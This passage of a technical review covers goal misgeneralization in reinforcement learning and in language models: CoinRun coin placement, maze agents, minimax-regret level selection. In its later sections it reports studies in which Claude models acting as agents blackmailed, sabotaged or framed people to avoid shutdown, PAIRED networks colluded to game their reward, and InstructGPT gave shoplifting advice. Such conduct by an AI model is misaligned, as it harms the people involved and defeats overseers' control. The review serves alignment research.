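Ignoring the coin would have lost the agent very little reward in those 2,000 levels, because an agent that runs right hits many coins by accident. In *CoinRun*, Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) trained an agent on 100,000 levels with the coin at the end, and it still collected 59% of randomly placed coins. If the same rate applies here, always running to the end would have lost the reward in about 41% of the changed levels, or 0.8% of all levels. These failures take up a larger share of the training steps, because an episode ends as soon as the agent takes the coin, but an agent that misses it can spend the rest of a 1,000-step episode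 jumping against the end wall.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues describe this experiment as showing that a 2% share prevents goal misgeneralization. This slightly overstates the original result, which was a large but incomplete improvement. They also point out that Langosco and colleagues tested no share between zero and 2%, so a much smaller one might have worked in CoinRun.

### Shares from 0.001% to 10% in the gridworlds

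Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested smaller shares in their own three gridworlds. They used domain randomization with $\alpha$ from 0.001% to 10%, plus 0% and 100% for comparison. They measured each agent's average return on 256 levels from the generator that separates the two goals.

At low values of $\alpha$, the agents pursued the proxy much as they did at zero. The value of $\alpha$ at which they began to reliably pursue the intended goal differed between the games. The table gives rough figures, with the numbers of mazes calculated from the length of each training run.

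| Game | Share needed | Mazes in a training run | Distinguishing mazes at that share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheese in the Corner | About 10% | 1.6 million | 160,000 |
| Keys and Chests | About 10% | 3.1 million | 310,000 |
| Cheese on a Dish | About 1% | 1.6 million | 16,000 |

In Cheese in the Corner, scattering the cheese in 1% of mazes was not enough, even though this gave the agent about 16,000 such mazes. In CoinRun, 2,000 levels with a moved coin were enough to change most of the agent's behaviour, although it could play each level many times. Neither the share nor the number of levels that separate the proxy from the goal is enough on its own to predict what an agent will learn in a different game.

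The change was also gradual. For Cheese in the Corner, the researchers took one trained agent for each value of $\alpha$ and tested it in 122 copies of the same maze, each with the cheese in a different square. Agents trained with a higher $\alpha$ could collect the cheese from more squares. Some agents had blind spots, where they missed the cheese although they found it elsewhere. The average return doesn't show this pattern, because an agent with a middling score may be reliable in half the maze and fail in the rest.

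In Keys and Chests, agents with $\alpha$ raised to 100% trained only on levels with many keys and few chests. They did worse on the original levels, which had few keys and many chests and were now unfamiliar to them.

### Why 2% is not a general threshold

The gridworld results already rule out 2% as a rule for all games. There are several likely reasons why the required share varies.

The share of distinguishing levels needed may depend on how much the agent has to learn from them. In Cheese on a Dish, the ordinary levels put the cheese and dish together all over the maze, so the agent learns to reach objects anywhere. It only has to learn from the rare levels which of the two objects to follow. In Cheese in the Corner, the ordinary levels always put the cheese in the same square, so the agent has to learn from the rare levels both to go after the cheese and to find its way to other squares.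 Keys and Chests may need a high share because an agent that collects too many keys usually still opens some chests, so it loses only part of the reward in each distinguishing level. Abdel Sadek and colleagues did not test these explanations.

A test of the network's inductive bias in Cheese on a Dish varied the number of channels that marked the dish in the agent's observation. With one channel instead of six, domain randomization became somewhat robust to goal misgeneralization even at small values of $\alpha$. Adding channels made it significantly more susceptible. The mazes and the reward were the same throughout, so the share an agent needs depends on how strongly its network is biased toward the proxy. A designer cannot calculate that share in advance without knowing the strength of the bias.

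The length of training also matters. Abdel Sadek and colleagues extended training in Cheese on a Dish from 200 million steps to 1,500 million, with three random seeds for each setting. At $\alpha=0.1\%$, the agents gradually stopped going to the dish. At lower shares, extra training brought diminishing returns. The researchers see this as consistent with their theorem about rare distinguishing levels, since longer training should reduce the tolerance $\varepsilon$. The 1% figure for this game therefore applies to training for 200 million steps.

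The CoinRun and gridworld teams also used different settings for PPO. The learning rate, which controls the size of each update, was ten times higher in CoinRun than in the gridworld. The bonus for varied actions was also ten times higher in CoinRun than in the two cheese games. A larger bonus might lead an agent to stumble on more moved coins, but no experiment has measured how much these settings affect the share of moved coins it needs.

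### How far the goal has to move

Shah and colleagues changed the range of coin positions in CoinRun. Their generator placed the coin at intervals of 10% of the level's length, between a chosen starting point and the right-hand end. When the starting point was 80% of the way along, the coin could appear at 80%, 90% or 100%. Agents trained on these levels collected coins anywhere in the level, including the middle, where they had never seen one in training. Shah and colleagues concluded that even mild diversity in the coin's position was enough to produce the intended goal.

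The coin's position varied only over a small range, but its three possible positions were equally likely, so it was away from the end in about two thirds of the levels. That is far more than the 2% that Langosco and colleagues tried.

In their maze experiment, Langosco and colleagues trained a separate agent for each size of the region where the cheese could appear. Agents trained with larger regions did better in mazes with cheese anywhere, but they still used location as a proxy until the region was quite large, which the researchers found somewhat surprising. In the largest mazes, which are 25 squares wide, a 5-by-5 region covers the last fifth of the width, just as the coins covered the last fifth of a CoinRun level.

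The contrast may come from what each game shows the player. CoinRun's picture follows the character and shows only the nearby part of the level. A coin 80% of the way along can look just like a coin halfway along, so an agent that learns to take the first will probably take the second. Maze shows the whole maze, so the network can see where the cheese is relative to the corner and can learn to respond to the cheese only when it is near the corner.

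Following the proxy also has different consequences in the two environments. A maze agent loses only a few steps by searching a small region around the corner, but a CoinRun agent that has run past a coin has to turn back, which it would never do if it had learned only to go right.

Neither team tested these explanations, and the two teams used different algorithms and networks. The CoinRun agents trained on a thousand times as many levels, which may have helped them generalize from three coin positions to the rest. To separate that effect from the others, researchers would need to train the same agent on the same range of positions with different numbers of levels.

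Abdel Sadek and colleagues also restricted the cheese to a square around the corner in the distinguishing levels of Cheese in the Corner. Domain randomization did badly with every size of square. At the shares of distinguishing levels they tested, a wider range of cheese positions did not make up for how rare those levels were.

### An agent that pursued both the cheese and the corner

The maze agents with intermediate regions could pursue either goal, depending on the maze. In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) studied the agent that Langosco and colleagues had trained with cheese in the upper right 5-by-5 region. In some mazes it went to cheese far outside that region, and in others it ignored the cheese and headed for the corner.

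To find out what determined the agent's choice, the researchers looked at mazes with a decision square, where the route to the cheese splits from the route to the corner. They ran the agent in 10,000 mazes, then removed those without a decision square and those with cheese in the training region. In the remaining 5,239 mazes, the agent reached the cheese 71.4% of the time.

Three distances predicted much of the variation:

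- the straight-line distance from the cheese to the corner;
- the number of steps from the decision square to the cheese;
- the straight-line distance from the decision square to the cheese.

The greater each distance was, the less likely the agent was to reach the cheese. A statistical model using all three distances predicted the outcome correctly in 82.4% of mazes, compared with 71.4% for always guessing that the agent would reach the cheese. The agent's choice therefore depended on the maze.

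The third distance is odd because a reward-maximizing agent would care about the number of steps it had to take, not the straight-line distance. Mini and colleagues suggest that seeing cheese nearby activates the agent's tendency to pursue it. They are more cautious about this distance than about the number of steps, because the two are closely correlated and hard to separate.

They also found 11 of 128 channels, in a layer about halfway through the network, whose activity tracked the position of the cheese. They replaced the activity in these channels with activity recorded in a different maze. This changed the agent's most likely action at the decision square in 40% of cases when the cheese was in a different place in the other maze, and in 11% when it was in the same place.

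These channels influenced where the agent went. When the researchers raised just one of the layer's 32,768 activation values, the agent often headed for the corresponding part of the maze. But it sometimes ignored the altered value, just as it sometimes ignored real cheese. A network can therefore detect the intended goal, use that information to choose its actions, and still go somewhere else. Better features for recognizing the goal would not necessarily have fixed this agent's behaviour.

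Mini and colleagues briefly examined agents from the same series with other region sizes. Those trained with regions of size 1 and 2 did not pursue cheese outside the upper right 5-by-5 squares. For every size from 3 to 15, the agent was less likely to reach the cheese when it was farther from the corner. Each estimate of this effect used only about 550 mazes, and the researchers warn against reading much into the exact sizes, but the direction was the same for all 13 agents. The corner seems to have kept some influence even on the agent trained with cheese throughout a 15-by-15 region.

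### Seeing moved coins without a reward

Moving the coin in some training levels means that the agent sees coins in new places and receives a reward only if it takes them. Armstrong and colleagues separated these two changes by showing an agent coins in new places without telling it which behaviour earned the reward.

Their method uses the Algorithm for Concept Extrapolation (ACE). The agent first trains on levels with the coin at the end, which provides examples of situations with and without a reward. It then explores 50 levels with randomly placed coins, moving mainly to the right, and records the first 50 steps of each. The game gives it no reward information in these levels.

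ACE compares the new pictures with the old ones and looks for different reward functions that fit the original training. In CoinRun it produced two, one for reaching the right-hand end and one for getting the coin. The agent can then show a person a high-scoring picture for each function and ask which is correct. Once the person has chosen the coin, the agent trains for another 100,000 steps on levels with moved coins, using the chosen function's estimates in place of the game's reward. A "prudent" version maximizes the average of the two functions without asking anyone.

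The researchers tested each agent on 50,000 levels with the coin in a random place.

| Agent | Levels in which it got the coin |
|---|---|
| Simple rule that moves and jumps right | 55.50% |
| Standard agent, trained with the coin at the end | 59.13% |
| Prudent ACE agent | 65.42% |
| ACE agent with one human choice | 71.70% |

The prudent agent's score shows that seeing moved coins can help even without any reward for taking them. Those levels showed that the original reward had two possible meanings, and the agent could improve its score by pursuing both. The information about which meaning was correct could not come from the levels and came from a person instead. The paper says the agent used no new reward information in the new levels. This is true of the game's own reward, but a person's choice between two reward functions is also information about the reward.

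ACE is therefore consistent with the argument that ordinary CoinRun levels favour neither goal. It suggests that a designer might identify the intended goal by answering one question instead of providing thousands of rewarded levels, provided the algorithm finds the right pair of candidates to ask about.

The scores warrant caution because Armstrong and co-author Rebecca Gorman were at Aligned AI, the company behind ACE, and had a commercial interest in its success. The algorithm is also proprietary, and the paper does not explain how ACE constructs the two reward functions, so other researchers cannot repeat the experiment from the description.

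That interest may also have coloured the presentation. The paper's full title refers to "solving" goal misgeneralization, but the best agent still failed to get the coin in 28% of levels. The paper claims a more than fourfold improvement by comparing the agents' margins over the simple rule, which were 16.20 points for ACE and 3.63 for the standard agent. ACE beat the standard agent by 12.57 points, which is still substantial. With 50,000 test levels, chance in the choice of levels can explain almost none of that difference, but the effect of chance in training is unknown because the paper gives one score per agent and no spread across random seeds. The paper also lacks a comparison agent that received the true reward in the same 50 levels, which would have shown how much of the benefit of that reward ACE recovered.

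### Varying the level count and the distinguishing share together

Each of the main experiments varied either the number of levels or the placement of the goal.

| Study | Training levels | Placement of the goal |
|---|---|---|
| Cobbe and colleagues, CoinRun | From 100 to unlimited | Always at the end |
| Langosco and colleagues, CoinRun | 100,000 | Random in a varying share of levels |
| Langosco and colleagues, Maze | 100,000 | Random within a region of varying size |
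| Shah and colleagues, CoinRun | About 100 million available | Random within a varying final part of the level |
| Abdel Sadek and colleagues, gridworlds | New levels in every batch | Separated from the proxy in a varying share of levels |

No published experiment appears to vary $N$ and $\alpha$ together in one grid. Brown and Young compared more than 100 ways of training an agent, but these differed in the goals and their order, and every episode used a new maze.

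The long training runs in Cheese on a Dish come closest to testing whether more levels can make up for a low share of distinguishing mazes. Because each round drew new mazes, extending training from 200 million to 1,500 million steps also raised the number of mazes from about 1.6 million to 11.7 million. At $\alpha=0.1\%$, the number of distinguishing mazes rose from about 1,600 to 12,000, and the agents began to pursue the cheese. But the agents also received more than seven times as many updates, so the experiment cannot show which change was responsible. Training for 1,500 million steps on a fixed set of 1.6 million mazes could help separate the two effects.

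A full grid of four level counts and five values of $\alpha$, with ten random seeds for each combination, would require 200 training runs. That would take about 130 GPU-hours in a gridworld where a run took about 40 minutes on one GPU, and about 6,000 hours in CoinRun, where a run takes about 30. Ten seeds might also be too few near a threshold, because Ramanauskas and Şimşek found that agents could prefer different objects when only the seed changed.

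Even without such a grid, the evidence supports the claim that moving the goal in some levels can change what an agent learns while $N$ stays at 100,000. The evidence that adding levels has no effect on which goal the agent learns is weaker, because it comes largely from comparing studies that used different algorithms and kept the goal in one place. Those studies do not show what extra levels do when a few levels already separate the goal from the proxy. It is also unknown whether moving the goal in 2% of levels would be enough in a set of 500 CoinRun levels, or whether a set of ten million would need a smaller percentage.

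## When general variety has separated proxy from goal without being designed to

The researchers who moved the coin in 2% of CoinRun levels already knew that agents tended to run to the right-hand end, but designers of a new training environment rarely know which proxy to worry about. They vary layouts, enemies and artwork to make the agent skilful, and some of that variety may penalize a proxy nobody has noticed.

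### What the variety has to supply

General variety can do the work of a deliberate change, such as moving the coin, only if it meets three conditions:

1. Disagreement: training includes situations in which following the proxy does badly on the intended goal.
2. Frequency: these situations come up often enough, and cost enough reward, to change what the agent learns.
3. Correct reward: the reward in these situations still pays for the intended goal.

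The need for disagreement between proxy and goal follows from the argument about reward in ordinary CoinRun. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026), a paper mainly about getting AI systems to answer questions truthfully, gives a general version of that argument. It defines a training environment as ambiguous between two goals if the same policies are optimal for both throughout training. Its lemma states that training in such an environment may produce an agent that pursues the wrong goal elsewhere.

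But removing ambiguity in this sense is not enough. In the maze with cheese in the corridor, the two goals have different optimal policies, yet a mouse that runs to the corner loses no reward.

How often proxy and goal must disagree in training depends on how the system learns. Shah and colleagues describe a toy assistant that books flights for Alice. It looks for weights on price, stops and night travel that reproduce her past choices. Alice likes cheap daytime flights, but in both of the choices the assistant has seen, she took the only non-stop flight, which left at night. The assistant may therefore conclude that she likes expensive night flights. One more list, with two non-stop daytime flights at different prices, would correct the mistake about price, and ordinary listings would probably soon supply one. A single example is enough because the assistant accepts only weights that reproduce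 every choice. PPO instead raises average reward across levels, so an agent can fail in rare levels and still score well. In the gridworlds, the agents needed disagreement in roughly 1% to 10% of levels.

The reward condition can fail when people supply the reward. InstructGPT, a language model that OpenAI trained to be helpful, truthful and harmless, gave detailed advice when a user asked how to steal from a grocery store. Shah and colleagues suggest that its training included few harmful requests, so giving an informative answer earned as much reward as pursuing the intended goal. But they note that OpenAI had told the people rating its answers to put helpfulness first. If the raters preferred the harmful answers, adding more harmful requests would have strengthened the proxy.

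### Longer episodes in Monster Gridworld

Monster Gridworld meets all three conditions once its episodes are long enough. Shah and colleagues placed the agent on a 14-by-14 grid with five monsters, five shields and five apples. Agents trained in 25-step episodes kept collecting shields after the monsters were gone, while agents trained in 100-step episodes switched to apples.

In a longer episode, a capable agent clears the grid of monsters and then has no use for more shields. If it did so by step 40 of a 100-step episode, a preference for shields would reduce its reward during the remaining 60% of steps. The reward is correct throughout, because the agent always gets one point for an apple and none for a shield.

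The number of episodes cannot explain the improvement, because the agents that learned the wrong goal played four times as many episodes for the same amount of training. Every agent trained for at least 3 billion steps, which is 120 million episodes of 25 steps or 30 million episodes of 100 steps.

Those agents collected more shields and fewer apples than agents trained on 200-step episodes, but even their behaviour fell between the intended goal and a complete preference for shields. Once the monsters were gone, the agents trained on longer episodes picked up shields at about the same rate as a randomly moving agent, which suggests that they were no longer seeking shields. These results are averages over eight agents for each episode length, after the researchers dropped the best and worst of ten.

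The researchers chose the 25-step limit to demonstrate goal misgeneralization, so the example does not show how often designers get this kind of help by luck. Episode length also affects how much time an agent has to benefit from a shield. To isolate the effect of monster-free situations, researchers could keep the 25-step limit and start some episodes without monsters.

### Disagreement that the agent creates by becoming skilled

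In Monster Gridworld, the informative situations appear only when the agent is good enough to destroy the monsters. Shah and colleagues found a more extreme case in Tree Gridworld, where an agent earns a point for each tree it chops and trains in a single endless episode. The grid holds up to ten trees. New trees appear more slowly when few are left, with a probability per step of about 29% with nine trees, 9% with one, and one in a million with none.

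While the agent was clumsy, it almost never chopped enough trees to slow their regrowth, so learning to chop faster served both "chop as fast as possible" and "chop sustainably". As it became skilled, it cut down all the trees in most of its 256 copies of the grid, and its reward stayed near zero for a long time. Eventually it learned to stop chopping when six or fewer trees remained.

The agent's own success produced situations that separated these two goals, so nobody had to add levels that did. But the agent had to cause the failure before learning from it, and it could recover only because trees occasionally grew back. In a version where trees could not grow back on an empty grid, the agent drove them extinct and never recovered.

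### What Procgen's generators separate by default

Procgen's designers aimed for variety in general, but one of their rules also removes many proxies. Cobbe and colleagues explain that when a generator places an object, it generally chooses uniformly at random among the valid locations. This works against every proxy based on a fixed location, without anyone having to list those proxies first. The rule applies to the cheese in Maze but not to the coin in CoinRun.

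The other games differ in the same way. For each of six games, the table lists a possible proxy and whether an ordinary training set would penalize it, as inferred from the game's published rules.

| Game | What earns reward | Possible proxy | Does ordinary training penalize the proxy? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maze | Reaching the cheese | Go to one corner | Yes. The cheese is at a random spot. |
| FruitBot | Mainly collecting fruit and reaching the end | Collect every object | Yes. About half the objects are not fruit and cost points. |
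| Plunder | Hitting enemy ships | Fire at every ship | Yes. Hitting a friendly ship costs time. |
| CoinRun | Taking the coin | Go to the right-hand end | No. The coin is always there. |
| Ninja | Taking the mushroom | Go to the end of the level | No. The mushroom is always there. |
| Jumper | Reaching the carrot | Follow the on-screen compass | No. The compass always points to the carrot. |

The rules show what training penalizes, but not what an agent learns. An agent trained on Ninja might still learn to seek the mushroom. In Maze, unlike CoinRun, testing an agent on ordinary unseen levels also shows which goal it pursues, because an agent that always went to the same corner would usually fail.

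CoinRun also shows that a feature can vary without becoming less useful as a proxy. Its generator changes the number of platform sections, so the coin's distance from the start varies. This penalizes an agent that runs a fixed distance and stops. But the end of the level moves with the coin, so an agent that runs to the end still reaches it. To separate a proxy from the goal, a generator has to vary one independently of the other.

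### A partner that was always right

The games with fixed goals are simple, and researchers deliberately built most demonstrations of goal misgeneralization. The agent that followed a misleading partner is a more natural example, because Shah and colleagues found the problem in a system that another team had built for a different purpose.

In *Learning Robust Real-Time Cultural Transmission without Human Data*, the Cultural General Intelligence Team (2022) set out to build an agent that could learn from others within a single episode. The agent has to visit coloured spheres in a hidden order that changes each episode. With five spheres, a random guess at the order is right one time in twelve, so it helps to watch an expert, a scripted bot that receives the correct order from the game.

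The training worlds ranged from 16 to 37 metres across, with different terrain, obstacles and sphere positions. The expert partner sometimes disappeared partway through, so the agent also had to remember the route. These disappearances penalized an agent that could only follow, but not one that trusted whatever its partner did, because every partner in training knew the right order.

The team's tests had the same gap, because they used worlds held out of training and recordings of human players who also knew the correct order. The problem appeared when Shah and colleagues introduced an "anti-expert" that always went to a wrong sphere next. The agent followed the anti-expert even though it could observe the penalties it was receiving.

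They credit the agent's creators with proposing a fix: training with a wider range of partners so that the agent learns to copy selectively. They do not report testing this on the agent, and it is unclear whether anyone has. Their own test of wider variety used coin positions in CoinRun.

The proposal would meet the disagreement condition only if some partners got the order wrong. Partners that differed in speed or route but always followed the correct order would make training more varied without penalizing an agent that follows its partner blindly. The reward would not need to change, since the game scores the agent's own visits whatever its partner does.

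The number of misleading partners would also matter. An agent that follows an expert to 20 spheres earns 20 points. If it followed an anti-expert instead, it would earn one point for the first sphere, which always counts as correct, and lose one for each of the other 19, for a total of −18. This is a much larger penalty than missing a coin, so a small share of misleading partners might be enough to separate the proxy from the goal. If half the partners were misleading, following would earn an average of one point, and the agent might learn to ignore partners.

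### Proxies that nobody listed

Targeted changes can separate the goal only from proxies that designers have thought of. Shah and colleagues give examples from medical imaging, where even single, well-defined tasks had proxies that were easy to overlook. A system for classifying skin lesions was more likely to call a lesion malignant if the picture included a ruler. Another, which looked for pneumonia in chest X-rays, was more likely to report it in images from hospitals with sicker patients.

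The best argument for general variety is that it can separate the goal from proxies the designers never considered. Suppose 20 features of an environment could serve as proxies, and the designers think of three. If they separate only those three from the goal, 17 remain. A generator that varies many features independently might separate 15, including at least 12 the designers missed. It would also protect them against mistakes about which proxies a network learns easily.

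But five proxies would remain, and the agent could learn any one of them instead of the goal. If the network's inductive bias favours one of those five, ruling out the other 15 may make no difference, and adding levels from the same generator would not help.

Generators also depend on their designers' foresight, because the designers decide which features the program can change. Shah and colleagues imagine an assistant that learned to arrange a user's social life before the COVID-19 pandemic. Even if its training covered many friends, restaurants and times of day, the assistant could still learn to book restaurants instead of finding out how its user wanted to meet. Nothing in its training would have penalized this, and few designers would have thought to include a pandemic.

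General variety and targeted changes can therefore each remove proxies that the other misses. Placing objects at random by default removes many proxies that nobody has listed, and designers can then look for features that still always accompany the reward. Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested training methods that automatically select informative levels. Such methods can make the rare levels where the proxy and the goal disagree more frequent in training, but something still has to produce those levels.

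### From game levels to language models

Language models learn from text as well as from rewards, so they have no exact equivalent of a game level. The closest match is a prompt or simulated situation, and researchers can vary how many they use or which features these contain.

In one small experiment, Shah and colleagues gave Gopher, a 280-billion-parameter language model, ten worked examples of a dialogue about arithmetic. A user asked for the value of an expression such as $x+y-3$, and the computer asked for the value of each unknown before answering. The letters and numbers varied, but every example had two unknowns. Gopher handled expressions with one or three unknowns correctly. When an expression had no unknowns, it often asked a pointless question, such as what the value of 6 was, despite instructions to answer once all the values were known.

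The model's behaviour fitted the proxy "ask at least one question before answering". More examples with two unknowns would not have counted against that proxy, nor would examples with one or three, because they all require a question. Only an expression without unknowns separates the proxy from the intended goal. The researchers varied the number of unknowns in testing but not in the worked examples, so the experiment shows that the proxy and the goal can differ but does not test a remedy.

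### Training close to the test and further away

A much larger study seems to favour breadth over targeted correction. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) tried to stop Anthropic's Claude models from misbehaving in fictional workplace dilemmas. In these tests, the model works as an autonomous agent with a goal, and it can achieve that goal or avoid being shut down by acting unethically, for example by blackmailing an employee, sabotaging research or framing someone for a crime. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved in an average of 22% of cases across the three kinds of test.

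The researchers first trained the model on dilemmas that closely resembled the tests, using only responses in which the assistant behaved well. They then improved those responses by adding more reasoning about ethics. For comparison, they built a "difficult advice" dataset in which a user faces the dilemma and the assistant gives advice. The table shows the results, with the amount of text measured in tokens (words or pieces of words).

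| Added training data | Tokens | Misbehaviour in the tests |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Similar dilemmas, with good behaviour | 30 million | 15% |
| Similar dilemmas, with better reasoning | About 30 million | About 3% |
| More of the same | About 85 million | About 1% |
| Advice to users facing dilemmas | 3 million | About 1% |

The advice data matched the best result on the tests using about one twenty-eighth of the text. It also did better on a separate automated audit for many kinds of misbehaviour. Training on dilemmas like those in the tests nearly eliminated the behaviour the tests measured but did not reduce misbehaviour on such audits.

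Kutasov and colleagues saw a similar pattern in released models. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had trained on the test-like dilemmas, almost never blackmailed anyone in the tests. But in situations far from its training, it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which had not trained on those dilemmas. This comparison is weaker evidence because the two models differed in many other ways.

These results do not compare the effect of level count with that of the share of levels that distinguish the proxy from the goal. The researchers changed who faced the dilemma and how closely the training resembled the test. The advice dataset was the smallest, and they did not establish that its situations were more varied. The closest equivalent to adding levels was the increase from about 30 million to 85 million tokens, which improved the test results. But training on those dilemmas already penalized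 the unwanted behaviour, which extra levels of ordinary CoinRun would not do.

The quality of the responses also had a large effect. In the last step of preparing the advice data, Claude rewrote each response to match its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should act and why. Without that step, the model misbehaved in 19% of cases. Kutasov and colleagues conclude that explaining why an action is right can teach more than demonstrating it. A CoinRun agent gets a reward when it takes the coin, but no explanation.

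In the game experiments, Langosco and colleagues also used training levels that were close to the test when they moved the coin in a few of them. They did not run an equivalent of the broader audit, such as testing the agents on levels where the coin had a new colour or stood beside a different attractive object. Separating the coin from the right-hand end might have left other proxies in place, just as placing a yellow line at random left its colour and shape paired.

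### Broader documents and broader environments

The online essay *Broadening the training set for alignment* distinguishes two ways to widen alignment training. Developers can add new types of decision, such as whether to evade human control, or new contexts in which the model makes decisions. The essay also warns that such training could backfire if it amounts to lying to a highly intelligent system.

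In one experiment, Kutasov and colleagues trained a model on documents about Claude's constitution and stories about AI systems that behaved well. The stories were not about blackmail, but training on both kinds of material reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. Larger collections tended to do better, although the smaller ones were not random samples of the larger, so they differed in content as well as size. The researchers suspect that the original model was relying on expectations about AI from its earlier training, which included science fiction. If so, the added training changed the model's inductive bias more than it separated a proxy from a goal.

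Another of their experiments comes closer to testing general variety. The model's earlier safety training was mostly chat without tools, whereas in the blackmail tests it acted as an agent with tools. The researchers took reinforcement learning environments based on harmful requests, left the user's messages unchanged, and added tool definitions and more varied background instructions. The tools were never useful for the task. Mixing these altered environments into training made the model improve faster on the tests, an effect the researchers describe as small but significant.

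Here the requests stayed the same while their context changed, much as Langosco and colleagues kept 100,000 levels and changed the coin's position. The added context may have separated a proxy from the goal by accident. A model that refused harmful requests only in plain chats would have earned full reward in the original environments but lost reward when tools were present. This is one possible explanation, but the experiment did not test for such a proxy. Some of the new background instructions were also written to make the harmful request seem acceptable, so the added variety was partly targeted. A clearer test would add only the unused tools and compare the effect with that of adding an equal number of new chat requests.

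### Targeted fixes that carried over

Training aimed at a particular failure sometimes works beyond the conditions it was developed in. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents design fixes for ten problems, including deception and excessive agreement with users. Each agent worked on one problem at a time and trained a model for about 30 minutes per attempt. The best fixes also worked on a benchmark the agents had not used, in simulated conversations with many turns, and on models up to 4.7 times larger.

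One reason may be that each fix had to improve several benchmarks at once. Anthropic's *Automated researchers can reliably mitigate alignment failures* (2026) lists three for privacy violations, for example. A fix that exploited a quirk of one benchmark would be less likely to succeed on all of them. The unused benchmark may also have been closer to the training than the broad audit that Kutasov and colleagues used. But the agents were free to choose their methods and data, and the study mainly compared their fixes with those of human researchers, so it cannot show whether several benchmarks worked better than one.

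Later experience at Anthropic suggests that transfer remains difficult. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, wrote that alignment training often generalizes poorly and that efforts to shape Claude's character often changed its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This is a research team's overall judgement, not the result of an experiment that varied the breadth of training. It is consistent with the finding that the test-like dilemmas failed to improve the audits, but it does not show whether the training needed more situations, different situations or better explanations.

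## Training methods that seek out the levels where proxy and goal differ

A training method can search for levels that the agent handles badly, even if the designer cannot name the proxies the agent might learn. For example, an agent that always heads for the corner of a maze does badly whenever the cheese is somewhere else. A search for poor performance should therefore find those mazes, and the method can then train the agent on them far more often than the generator produces them.

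This approach is part of unsupervised environment design. *Dreaming in Code for Curriculum Learning in Open-Ended Worlds* (2026) describes it as a game between a "student" (the agent) and a "teacher" that picks levels by some score. Domain randomization is the special case in which every level has the same score and the teacher picks at random.

### Regret

The most common score is regret, the return an agent loses in a level compared with the best policy for that level:

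$$G^{R}(\pi;\theta)=\max_{\pi'}V^{R}(\pi';\theta)-V^{R}(\pi;\theta)$$

Suppose the corner is eight steps from the mouse in two mazes. In maze A the cheese is in the corner, and in maze B it is down a side branch, five steps from the mouse. One agent goes to the corner and stays there. Another always gets the cheese but takes 20 more steps than it needs to. At a discount factor of 0.999, their regrets are as follows.

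| Agent | Regret in maze A | Regret in maze B | Average if 1% of mazes are like B | Highest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goes to the corner | 0 | 0.996 | 0.010 | 0.996 |
| Gets the cheese 20 steps late | 0.020 | 0.020 | 0.020 | 0.020 |

Ordinary training compares policies by their average, so it favours the agent that ignores the cheese. The minimax expected regret objective compares them by their worst case and favours the slow agent that gets the cheese:

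$$\min_{\pi}\;\max_{\Lambda}\;G^{R}(\pi;\Lambda)$$

Here $\Lambda$ is a distribution over levels, and $G^{R}(\pi;\Lambda)$ is the policy's average regret under it. An adversary chooses $\Lambda$ to maximize that average. Against the corner-seeking agent, it would choose maze B every time, and the agent could reduce its regret only by learning to go to the cheese.

Choosing levels for low return rather than high regret fails when some levels are impossible. In about 18% of the corner mazes that Abdel Sadek and colleagues generated, walls cut the mouse off from the cheese. When their adversary looked for the lowest return, impossible mazes made up about 80% of its selection for most values of $\alpha$, and the agents did not learn to handle even ordinary levels. An impossible maze has zero regret because even the best policy earns nothing there.

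### What Theorem 2 guarantees

Under ordinary training, a policy can pursue the proxy everywhere and still count as near-optimal if distinguishing levels are rare enough. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove in their Theorem 2 that this cannot happen under minimax expected regret. If a policy's worst-case regret is within $\varepsilon$ of the lowest achievable, its average return in deployment is within $\varepsilon$ of the best possible. The guarantee holds for every value of $\alpha$, and the designer does not need to know the proxy.

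A policy that can see the whole of each level could in principle act optimally in all of them, so the lowest achievable worst-case regret is zero. A policy whose worst-case regret is at most $\varepsilon$ also has an average regret of at most $\varepsilon$ under every distribution of levels, including the deployment distribution. With a tolerance of 0.02, it loses at most 0.02 in deployment. The policy constructed earlier to show the weakness of ordinary training had the same tolerance and lost more than 0.45.

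Conversely, a policy that stays within $\varepsilon$ of the best return under every possible distribution must approximately solve the minimax regret problem.

The theorem depends on several assumptions. The first is that the adversary always finds the distribution with the highest regret. This assumption can be relaxed, because an adversary that falls short by $\delta$ only weakens the guarantee from $\varepsilon$ to $\varepsilon+\delta$.

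The adversary must also be able to choose the distinguishing levels that matter in deployment, and the agent must be able to train on them. If the adversary can choose only among ordinary CoinRun levels, an agent that runs right has zero regret in all of them, and the theorem gives no guarantee about levels with the coin elsewhere.

The reward must also be correct in the distinguishing levels, where errors could do more harm than under ordinary training. Suppose a programming mistake rewards the agent for reaching the corner in a few mazes with scattered cheese. An agent that goes to the cheese would have high regret in those mazes, so the adversary would select them and training would teach the agent to go to the corner.

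Finally, the basic theorem assumes that the agent sees the whole level, as it does in the gridworlds but not in CoinRun. Suppose the cheese is behind one of two doors, the agent cannot tell which, and it has time to open only one. Its best strategy is to choose a door at random, which still leaves a worst-case regret of about half a point. Once the agent's regret in all other levels is below that, the objective does not reward further improvement there, even if the agent still follows a proxy in some of them.

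*Refining Minimax Regret for Unsupervised Environment Design* (Beukman, Coward et al., 2024) showed that learning can stall when the adversary keeps choosing levels where regret cannot fall any further, and the agent stops improving on other levels. The paper's algorithm, ReMiDi, lets the agent keep learning past that point. Abdel Sadek and colleagues suggest that a refinement of this kind could repair the guarantee for agents that see only part of a level.

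### How prioritized level replay and ACCEL choose levels

PAIRED, the first regret-based method, appeared in 2020. It trains a separate network to build levels. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) describes a version in which the builder starts with an empty 5-by-5 grid, takes ten steps to place walls, lava, monsters and locked doors, and then places the goal and the agent. PAIRED estimates regret by training a second player, the antagonist, and subtracting the agent's score from the antagonist's.

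That estimate is itself a proxy. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) reports that PAIRED's networks learned to collude. The builder is supposed to set a fair test for both players, but it gets more reward when it helps the antagonist succeed.

Later methods dropped the trained builder. Prioritized level replay keeps a store of useful levels instead, and *SPADE* (2026) credits it with choosing levels about as well as PAIRED at a lower computing cost. Abdel Sadek and colleagues used a variant with a store of 4,096 levels, which repeatedly does one of two things:

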